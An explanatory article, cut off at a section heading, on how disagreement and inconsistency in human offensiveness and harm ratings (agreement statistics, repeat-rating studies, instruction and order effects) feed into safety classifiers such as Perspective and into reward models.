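# How unstable offensiveness judgments propagate into safety classifiers and reward models

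## What are offensiveness ratings, and what is trained on them?

An offensiveness rating is a person's judgment of whether a text is offensive, toxic, hateful or harmful. Companies and researchers collect many such ratings, often from paid crowd workers, and train two kinds of model on them. A safety classifier scores texts for toxicity or for breach of a policy, and websites and chatbot developers use the scores to filter what people post and what chatbots write. A reward model scores chatbot responses by how much people would prefer them, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. In both cases the ratings serve as the standard of what is correct, but raters disagree with one another. Their answers also shift with the wording of the question and the texts they have just read, and sometimes for no visible reason. Many studies have measured this instability,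 but far fewer have trained a model on the ratings to see how much of it carries over.

### From a comment to a decision

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses the borderline comment "You're being ridiculous" in an invented example. One rater calls it offensive on two separate occasions, a second rater calls it inoffensive both times, and both later stand by their answers.

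Suppose five raters see the comment and two call it toxic. Combining their answers into a training target is called aggregation. A majority vote labels the comment "not toxic", while a soft label records the share of raters who called it toxic, here 0.4. Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments, uses soft labels, according to TensorFlow's documentation. If one more rater had called the comment toxic, the majority label would have changed to "toxic" and the soft label would have risen to 0.6. Such splits are common. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way on 85% of comments, though that figure also counts disagreement about whether they would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform.

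Training adjusts the classifier's parameters so that its outputs match the labels on many thousands of comments as closely as possible. The trained classifier then gives each new comment a score, usually between 0 and 1. For years the best-known safety classifier was Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The sample request in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* returns a toxicity score of 0.9.

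A score has no effect on a comment until someone picks a threshold. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, an older manual for a comment system that used Perspective, gives a default of 0.8. If a comment scores above that, the system warns the writer and lets them edit it. If the revised comment still scores above 0.8, the system withholds it and sends it to a moderator. A comment at 0.79 therefore appears immediately, while one at 0.81 triggers a warning, although readers would be unlikely to notice a difference between them.

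If a model trained on soft labels gives a text a score of 0.8, this may roughly mean that 80% of people would find it toxic, provided the text resembles the model's training data. Perspective's scores can't be read this way. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that they correspond neither to severity nor to agreement among raters, and that Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. Researchers who used Perspective chose cut-offs such as 0.7 study by study and often did not report them.

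### From a preference to a reward

Reward models usually start from comparisons. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a bald colleague. Response A teases the colleague; response B suggests a joke about the office printer instead. Raters see both and choose one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

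P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the raters' choices by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability over all the pairs.

If three of five raters choose B, a reward model fitted to this pair alone would score B higher than the other response by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If four of five choose B, the gap would be ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so one changed answer more than triples it. Real reward models fit many pairs at once, which dampens the effect of any single answer, but many preference datasets hold only one choice per pair.

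The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result, so a score of zero doesn't mean "inoffensive". A rater who prefers B may find both jokes offensive, or neither.

### What the words cover

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters' instructions counted a comment as toxic if it met either condition, though most readers would take the definition to require both. A rude remark that would drive nobody away therefore still counted. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports that the raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic".

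Offensive language is an umbrella term for strongly impolite or rude text, often with profanity. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) distinguishes it from abusive language, which has a strong element of intent, and treats hate speech as a subset of both. Datasets differ in what they count as offensive. Under one definition reproduced in *Define Your Terms* (2024), a post is offensive if it could offend anyone.

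*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. This definition is meant to exclude much offensive language, such as slurs in quoted rap lyrics. Hate speech can also contain no offensive language, as was the case for about 55% of the hate speech in *THOS* (2023), a dataset of tweets that labels the two separately.

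Harmfulness differs from offensiveness because it concerns what a text could lead to. Polite instructions for making a poison are harmful without being rude. Guard models, the safety classifiers placed around chatbots, often define harm this way. The operator of Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, two guard models with public weights, supplies the definition as a written policy each time the model runs, so "harmful" means whatever the policy lists.

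"You're being ridiculous" is arguably toxic under Jigsaw's rating rule and offensive under the could-offend-anyone rule. It is not hate speech under Davidson and colleagues' definition, and it would count as harmful under few chatbot policies. Four teams could each apply one of these standards with perfect consistency and still produce contradictory datasets, and in the pooled data the contradictions would look like careless rating. The size of the problem is hard to judge because documentation is thin. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hateful, abusive or offensive text. They found that 17% had no reported definition, 53% used an earlier one and 30% used a new one. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) notes that definitions mostly take the form of rating guidelines, which are meant to produce labels consistent enough to train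 on.

Such a mismatch can ruin a result. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective against human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. At the best possible threshold, Perspective had an F1 score of 0.33, where 1 would mean it flagged every uncivil tweet and no others.

### Measuring agreement

The usual check on a set of ratings is how often raters agree. Raw agreement flatters, because two people who mostly answer "not toxic" will coincide often by luck. Kappa and alpha correct for this. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and come out around 0 when raters agree no more than chance would have them do. Suppose two raters label the same 100 comments:

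| | Rater 2: toxic | Rater 2: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: toxic** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Rater 1: not toxic** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments. If each had handed out labels at random, keeping to a rate of 20% toxic, they would have agreed on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was attainable beyond chance:

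kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Krippendorff's alpha compares the raters' actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. If all 200 ratings are pooled, 40 toxic and 160 not, two drawn at random would differ 32.2% of the time (2 × 40 × 160 / (200 × 199)). The raters differed on 20% of comments.

alpha = 1 − 0.200 / 0.322 = 0.378

Here the two scores nearly coincide. Alpha has the advantage that it also handles more than two raters, missing ratings and graded scales.

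Both depend on how common the label is. Had the raters each called half the comments toxic and again agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.60. The tweet dataset of Davidson and colleagues shows how a high raw figure can mislead. The crowdsourcing platform reported an agreement score of 92%, but the raters put about three quarters of the tweets in one category, "offensive but not hate speech", which makes a high score easier to reach. A majority labelled 5% of the tweets hate speech, but the raters were unanimous for only 1.3%, so at least one rater had disagreed with the label on roughly three quarters of the tweets that entered the dataset as hate speech.

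### Labelling as measurement

Even a kappa of 0.9 would not have shown that the raters were rating the right thing. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes this argument from a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers on labelling teams. It borrows a distinction from the social sciences, where a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result and valid if it captures the intended concept. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, but raters can agree because they all misread the concept, share a prejudice or resolve a vague instruction in the same way.

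Davidson and colleagues found a likely example of raters agreeing on the wrong label. Their definition of hate speech covers insults to any targeted group, yet the raters tended to label racist and homophobic terms as hate speech and sexist ones as only offensive. Whether the raters were wrong is debatable, given how casually people use some of those words, but their agreement with each other can't settle the question. Low agreement is also inconclusive, because if a dataset is meant to record who takes offence at what, it would be suspicious for raters not to disagree.

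A better diagnosis needs to know where the variation comes from. It can enter through the item, the rater, the occasion, the instrument or the rater pool. Chew and colleagues put the first three into a statistical model, in which the label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t depends on five quantities:

Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ)

Here μⱼ is the reading of the item that people share, and βⱼ is the item's difficulty. The paper's invented example of a difficult item is "Oh, that's just perfect", which might be praise or sarcasm. Both raters change their answer on the second occasion, and neither can afterwards endorse what they said. δᵢⱼ is a rater's personal but stable reading of an item, as with the two people who differ over "You're being ridiculous". ρᵢ is a rater's standing habit, such as missing sarcasm that they would condemn if they noticed it. σᵢⱼₜ covers the remaining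 variation, which depends on the occasion, as when a tired rater marks a remark as offensive but does not on another day.

Whether δᵢⱼ counts as error depends on which answer is treated as correct. Chew and colleagues tested this on 500 items for which four raters had judged whether one sentence follows from another, then reviewed their own and each other's answers two months later. When the consensus label counted as correct, errors varied more by item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than by rater (0.30) or occasion (0.22). When each rater's own later judgment counted as correct, errors varied far more by rater (1.19) than by item (0.05). The same answers can therefore suggest either that the items are hard or that the raters differ. Results from four raters on a logic task are weak evidence of the proportions to expect for offensive text, where personal readings presumably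 matter more.

The model does not yet include the other two sources, the instrument and the rater pool. The instrument is how a team asks for the rating, including the instructions, definitions, answer scale, screen layout and order of items. The rater pool is the group from which the team draws its raters. Either can shift many raters' answers in the same direction, and averaging over more raters removes scattered lapses but not a shared shift. Kappa and alpha also barely detect these effects, because all the ratings in a dataset normally share one instrument and one pool. Detecting them requires a second collection with different instructions or different people. Outsiders often cannot tell what to vary, because 78 of the 135 datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey come with no information about who the raters were.

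### Which systems depend on the ratings

Perspective shows how widely one set of ratings can be used. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that used it: 83 evaluated it, 50 used it as a measuring tool for social science, 29 used it to remove text from language models' training data, and 61 used it to grade or probe language models. In some cases Perspective both supplied the training labels and graded the resulting model, so the model could score well by reproducing a quirk in the original ratings.

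Perspective is in its last weeks and will close after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, one of the replacements, is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, but the model behind its name may change. Operators of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma can fix the model version and write their own policy, which leaves them to define what should be flagged. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, so the judgments of Jigsaw's raters will continue to shape moderation after Perspective closes.

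## Does the same rater give the same answer twice?

Crowd workers who judge the same texts again after two weeks or more repeat about three answers in four. Few teams have checked this. In *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that report within-rater agreement, which is how often one rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions. More than half of those papers concern machine translation, and one concerns abusive language. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that its team knew of no earlier hate-speech project that had checked this.

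In most of the 56 papers, the items are repeated within a single session, so raters may remember their first answers. In the two papers that varied the time between ratings, raters were less consistent after longer intervals.

### Hate speech, two weeks later

In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English whether each of 96 texts, half in German and half in English, was hateful. They asked again at least two weeks later, with half of the texts replaced by expert translations into the other language. The results cover the 22 people who finished both rounds and passed every attention check.

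Raters repeated 74.5% of their answers, a kappa of 0.49. Individuals ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest scorer reversed four answers out of five, more than would be expected from random answering, and may have mixed up the two options, whose order the team shuffled. Without that person the average would be about 77%. Changing the language did not reduce consistency, as raters repeated 76.9% of answers when the language changed and 72.3% when it stayed the same. Agreement also did not seem to fall further between two weeks and eight, though the data are sparse.

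Crowd workers given a one-sentence definition are probably near the low end of self-consistency. In the one earlier project on abusive language, closely supervised experts reached a kappa of 0.89.

### What a majority vote removes

Individual raters changed a quarter of their answers, but the majority label of the same 22 raters changed for only about 11 of the 96 texts (88.4% unchanged, kappa 0.77). Random changes tend to cancel out, because the count stays the same when one rater moves from "hateful" to "not hateful" and another moves the opposite way.

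Random flips alone don't explain the 11 changed labels, though, because a majority vote of 22 raters should have been more stable. Suppose that all the raters shared one reading of each text and each departed from it 15% of the time, independently. Each would then repeat 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of their answers, which is the observed figure, but the majority would almost never change. The most likely explanation is that the raters were almost evenly divided on some texts, where two or three changed answers can change the majority. Any two raters agreed only 64.2% of the time. Many raters may also have moved in the same direction between the rounds, and the published figures aren't enough to rule this out.

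Few training sets have 22 ratings per item. Under the same assumptions, with three raters per item, only about 89% of majority labels would stay the same if the raters repeated the task, even with no divided texts.

### Disagreeing with oneself and with others

In the 2025 follow-up, Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 American crowd workers label 50 items from each of four tasks twice, again two weeks apart. The researchers chose items on which the original raters had disagreed, so the self-agreement figures are probably lower than they would be for a random sample.

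| Task | Within-rater agreement | Between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |

Rater consistency on offensive language fell between that on the two supposedly objective language tasks (the last two in the table). No single rater lowered the overall average much, since individuals ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%.

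Comparing the two columns gives a rough idea of how much disagreement reflects differing opinions. On offensive language, two raters differed 31.7% of the time, and one rater differed from their own earlier answer 25.6% of the time. If only a rater's lasting views link their answers on the two occasions, about four fifths of the disagreement between raters would remain even if they all held the same views. For the hate-speech experiment, the share is about seven tenths (25.5 out of 35.8). Both samples are small, and a more varied rater pool would presumably have more lasting differences. Still, a split vote does not always mean that the raters hold different views.

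Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to make this distinction for each item using a grid. Each percentage is the share of the 50 offensive-language items that fell in that cell.

| | Low between-rater agreement | High between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **High within-rater agreement** | Subjective: raters hold different but stable views (18%) | Straightforward (38%) |
| **Low within-rater agreement** | Ambiguous or difficult, or poorly rated (30%) | Systematic errors or changing values (14%) |

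To validate the grid, two postdoctoral researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels were not significantly related to the agreement scores (p = 0.26). But the researchers hardly agreed with each other (kappa was 0.26 for offensive language and 0.02 for the reference task), so even a sound grid could have failed this test. Also, with 16 raters, an item's within-rater agreement has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so many items will end up in the wrong cell by chance.

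Raters can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two chatbot responses from 1 to 5, and no score changed by more than one point when repeated. Yet alpha between raters was only 0.37 for overall similarity. The consistency test was lenient, though, because one point is a quarter of the scale's range.

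### Answers with no opinion behind them

Tiredness and misreading can explain some changed answers, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many raters have no settled preference to report. They draw partly on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no view and to answer anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

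The other idea, from psychology, is that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A rater who sees a chatbot decline to judge a celebrity may think first of balance and score the reply highly, or think first of evasiveness and mark it down. Both reactions are sincere, so a constructed preference carries some information about the rater's values. Ghafouri and colleagues object to treating it as the same kind of noise as a non-attitude, which carries no such information.

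To measure the problem, the researchers reanalysed two public datasets. Neither was designed to repeat items, so they looked for similar prompts instead. They converted each prompt into a vector with a small language model and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. They counted a rater's scores for two similar prompts as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of roughly 100.

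| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What raters scored | Quality of a chatbot's response | Harm of helping with a prompt |
| Similarity required | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are weaker evidence of rater inconsistency than they seem. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), participants scored up to four responses to each opening prompt, all from different models. Two scores for one prompt may therefore belong to different responses, which a rater can reasonably score differently. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. The 56.4% figure seems to have the same problem. A robustness check in the appendix includes 43,933 similar pairs, close to the 42,306 comparisons between different opening responses that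 Kirk and colleagues report. The inconsistency rate in that check stays near 54% or 55% whether the similarity threshold is 0.60 or 1.00.

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model all matched. One rater had given the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors and one as a real but unsettled view. They based this partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting or pleasantry as a non-attitude.

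These 44 cases also can't show how common such swings are, because cases were included only if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Kirk and colleagues had looked at duplicates without that requirement. In 44 cases of their own, nearly all of them identical responses to a single prompt, the same rater's scores differed by a median of one point and a mean of 5.8.

### Are the similar prompts equivalent?

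The task in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is closer to offensiveness rating. In that study, 100 Americans scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for the harm that a helpful answer would do. Only seven pairs of prompts passed the similarity threshold, and one researcher on Ghafouri's team judged three of those pairs to be equivalent. Across those three, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% differed by more than 30.

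| Pair | Mean scores | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in a closed-source app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

These prompts are probably not equivalent. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each seed prompt, graded from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two per seed. Close pairs in the final dataset are thus likely to be versions of the same seed, written to differ in harm. In the reactor pair, one prompt asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output. Raters as a group found the first more harmful by 15 points, which random flips would not produce.

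The app pair has a different problem. One version says the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses. Ghafouri and colleagues expect a similar reassurance to lower the harm score in a pair about self-injury, but here they treat it as only a difference in wording.

The 16.7% includes both instability and reasonable responses to real differences, so it is probably too high an estimate of how often raters contradict themselves by more than 30 points. Some of it is surely contradiction, since one rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0.

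### Do inconsistent raters see less harm?

The most consequential claim is that inconsistent raters tend to score harm lower. On PluriHarms prompts, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. If that held, a dataset that treats all raters alike would understate harm.

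The measure behind this claim does not use repeated or near-identical prompts. It groups the prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and computes for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

The prompts within a theme differ in severity by design. A rater who carefully separates a mild privacy question from a request to stalk someone will therefore have a higher ratio than one who condemns both, even though a low ratio is supposed to indicate stable preferences.

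Strict raters can also look consistent because their ratings reach the top of the scale. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts on a theme 40, 55, 70, 85 and 100. A strict rater who sees the same differences but starts 30 points higher cannot go above 100, so gives 70, 85, 100, 100 and 100. The variance falls from 450 to 144. Dividing by each rater's overall variance corrects for this only in part. Suppose both also score five mild prompts in steps of ten, the lenient rater from 0 to 40 and the strict one from 30 to 70. The ratio of theme variance to overall variance is then about 0.47 for the lenient rater and 0.24 for the strict one on the first theme, and 0.21 and 0.34 on the mild theme. The strict rater still has the lower average. A ceiling could therefore create at least some of the link between consistency and strictness, though how much of the 13 points it explains is unknown.

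The 18.6% figure also has an arithmetic problem. In the simulation behind it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the score exceeded 50. The label flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half instead of from all raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum, 28 prompts or 18.7%, but removing the inconsistent half flips only 17, or 11.3%. Likewise, if two equal halves differ by 13.2 points, dropping one moves the overall mean by about 6.6.

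Even the 11.3% lacks a baseline, because removing a random half of the raters would also flip some prompts near the threshold. The simulation does show that a panel of stricter raters produces different labels, which matters for anyone who filters raters by a statistic that correlates with strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Could it all be inattention?

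Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and judge clear cases consistently. Li and colleagues had excluded eight of 108 participants for failing an attention check, and the rest gave clearly harmful prompts a mean rating of 92 and clearly benign ones a mean of 7, so they were not clicking at random. But three checks among about 150 prompts will miss someone whose attention lapses occasionally, and clear cases are easy to get right at a glance. In the hate-speech experiment, the rater who repeated only 20% of their answers had passed all eight checks.

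Their second reply is that inconsistency varies with wording and content, which pure carelessness would not explain. The point is fair in principle, but the evidence for it depends on the disputed pairs and on the researchers' own sorting of the 44 cases. Lapses of attention should also change more answers on borderline items, where skimming over a phrase can decide the answer.

Planned repeats would distinguish between these explanations better than accidental repeats do, and they are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. In *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset on manipulation in teenagers' conversations, each rater labels 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again without access to the earlier answers.

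## How much do instructions, order and context change ratings?

Instructions have the largest measured effect on ratings of any part of the rating task that researchers have varied. In one experiment on hate speech, agreement (kappa) was almost 0.8 among raters given detailed guidelines and 0.2 among raters who gave their own opinion. An item's position in a batch changes ratings by a few percentage points. Showing raters the preceding conversation changes about one label in twenty in ordinary comment sections, but over a third in a set of Reddit comments that researchers selected using hate words. Most of this evidence is about labels, though several studies of conversational context also trained classifiers.

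### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

A team can ask raters what they think of a text, or ask them to apply someone else's standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. Descriptive ratings work like a survey, so disagreement may be a real finding. Prescriptive ratings suit a company that moderates by a fixed policy, where disagreement means that a rater has misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. Röttger and colleagues complain that most teams never choose between the two, and end up with data that is neither a survey of opinion nor a consistent application of one standard.

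In one experiment, 60 raters were randomly assigned to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 tweets, from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues, as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

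The short definition did not help. Raters who had it did not differ systematically from the opinion group in which posts they disagreed about, which suggests that they relied on their own views.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often raters answered "hateful". Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

chance agreement = (raw agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

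For the opinion group, the agreement expected by chance is (0.739 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.674, which means raters gave the rarer answer about 20% of the time. The same calculation puts the rarer answer at 20% for the short definition and 17% for the detailed guidelines. If "hateful" was the rarer answer, as seems likely, the guidelines hardly changed how often raters chose it, and mainly led them to choose it for the same posts. A majority vote would probably label more posts hateful under the guidelines, because votes scattered across different posts rarely form a majority on any one of them.

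An earlier experiment also found little benefit from a definition alone. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Roß, Rist and colleagues (2016) showed potentially hateful messages about the European refugee crisis to two groups of internet users, one of which first read a definition of hate speech. Reading the definition brought that group's opinions partly into line with it, but inter-rater reliability stayed very low.

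Useful guidelines seem to come from working through disputed examples. In *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (Grimminger and Klinger, 2021), two students labelled tweets about the 2020 US election in rounds of 100. In the first round, their agreement on hateful or offensive speech was no better than chance (kappa = −0.02). They discussed the tweets they disagreed on and expanded the guidelines to stress that name-calling such as "Dementia Joe" and "DonTheCon" counts as offensive. Kappa rose to 0.42. They then discussed their disagreements again and added offensive abbreviations such as "BS", and kappa reached 0.73. A third student, working from the finished guidelines, reached a kappa of 0.62 with one of the first two.

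Only about 12% of the tweets in the full dataset are hateful or offensive, so each round probably contained about a dozen such tweets, and each kappa could easily be off by 0.2. The drop from 0.73 to 0.62 may be due to chance, but the rise from zero is too large for that.

The team decided through discussion what the label would mean, and another team could just as easily have agreed that political nicknames are acceptable. One student then labeled all 3,000 tweets alone, so there are no other labels to average out that student's mistakes.

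Instructions can also give raters information about the writer. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black raters were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues tested prompts that drew raters' attention to a tweet's likely dialect. The prompts reduced the racial bias in the ratings but did not eliminate it. Presumably they reminded raters that a word that sounds insulting in one dialect can be ordinary in another.

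### Why raters depart from the instructions

Low agreement does not show why raters disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish between raters who misread the task, policies that are too vague, and raters whose values differ. Better training could fix the first problem and clearer wording the second, but the third requires deciding whose judgment should count. Asking raters for their reasons is expensive, and people often cannot report them accurately, so the team tries to infer each rater's rules from the labels alone.

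The method uses a language model to check each text for a list of concepts, such as a mention of weapons or a chatbot changing the subject. The researchers then fit a short set of rules to one rater's labels, of the form "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is". Differences between two raters' rules suggest why their labels differ. As a test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted rules showed this difference.

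The team then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of a chatbot's responses in each of 350 conversations. It compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot, which had responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues call the first pattern a misreading and attribute the others to the policy, which does not make clear whether deflection is acceptable.

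Researchers fitted rules to the majority labels of demographic groups to look for differences in values. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and then asked about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The sorting depends heavily on interpretation, because a rater who found the policy unclear and one who understood it but disagreed may both mark a deflection as unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that vagueness and differing values are often hard to tell apart. When they compared raters with the experts, they looked for rules that a rater had and the experts lacked, so the comparison can explain why a rater was stricter than the experts but not why a rater was more lenient.

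*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline the rater relied on for each label. Researchers could then tell whether two raters had applied different guidelines or read the same one differently. Raters would have to do more work, but researchers could separate at least some misreadings from disputes about wording without statistical inference.

### Which question comes first

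Screen layout can change ratings even when the wording stays the same. In a 2022 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked raters whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Splitting the questions across two screens changed the rates of these labels by five to seven percentage points (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*). The raters' first language also made a significant difference (Beck, 2025, *Improving Annotation Quality*).

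The 2024 paper uses a later set of 3,000 tweets, which raters had labelled in the five screen formats of an experiment by Kern and colleagues. Its regressions give approximate label rates for the middle of a batch, which show how much question order mattered.

| Format | Hateful | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 27% | 52% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 30% | 59% |
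| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28% | 58% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 33% | 54% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 32% | 59% |

Raters were asked whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. When they answered both questions before moving to the next tweet, the order of the questions hardly mattered. Order mattered more when they went through the whole batch once for each question. They called fewer tweets offensive if that question came in the second pass. Rates for both labels were lowest when a single screen offered hate speech, offensive language and neither as options. Some raters may have treated the first two as alternatives.

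### The first tweet and the fiftieth

The same data suggest that raters become slightly more lenient as they work. Each of the 908 raters had a batch of 50 tweets. Beck and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 44,550 answers to each question. By this estimate, raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. When they analysed the five formats separately, the decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of format and question.

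This evidence is weaker than the number of ratings implies. The team shuffled each batch once, and all 15 of its raters saw the tweets in that order. If slightly more hateful tweets happened to land near the beginning, the line would slope downwards even if the raters never changed. Beck and colleagues mention failed randomisation as a possible explanation, but their published standard errors match those for 44,550 independent answers. Suppose that two raters' answers about the same tweet have a correlation of 0.3. The standard errors should then be larger by a factor of

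√(1 + 14 × 0.3) ≈ 2.3

The decline for offensive language would still be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, but the one for hate speech would be only about 1.7, below the usual threshold of roughly 2.

If the decline is real, it could come from fatigue or contrast. Tired or bored raters may stop looking for anything objectionable and settle for "no". With contrast, a merely rude tweet looks mild after a run of vicious ones. Most tweets in this collection are offensive, so raters could come to see stronger language as normal over the batch. Beck and colleagues lean towards fatigue because the workload was similar in all five formats, and the differences between formats did not fit the pattern they expected from contrast. This supports fatigue only by ruling out contrast, and the estimates for individual formats are noisy.

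The design cannot separate fatigue from contrast, because every rater saw the same tweets in the same order. If the researchers had shuffled the batch separately for each rater, they could have tested for fatigue by comparing ratings of the same tweet early and late in the batch, and for contrast by comparing its ratings after a mild tweet and after a vicious one. Longer batches would also help, because fatigue should keep growing while contrast should level off once raters get used to the material.

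Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a rater's answers to consecutive items were correlated in three crowdsourced datasets. They found that the previous item could shift the next answer towards it or away from it. Contrast would explain only the shift away. If both effects occur in offensiveness ratings, they could partly cancel in the average, and a small overall trend could hide larger effects on individual texts.

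Shuffling also affects what a model can learn from the ratings. If everyone sees a particular tweet late in the batch, all its raters may be a little too lenient, and a majority vote won't correct the error. Shuffling the tweets separately for each rater gives every tweet a mixture of early and late ratings. The ratings may still be slightly lenient overall, but the error is no longer concentrated in particular tweets. Beck and colleagues recommend random ordering until someone establishes the cause of the order effect.

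### With and without the conversation

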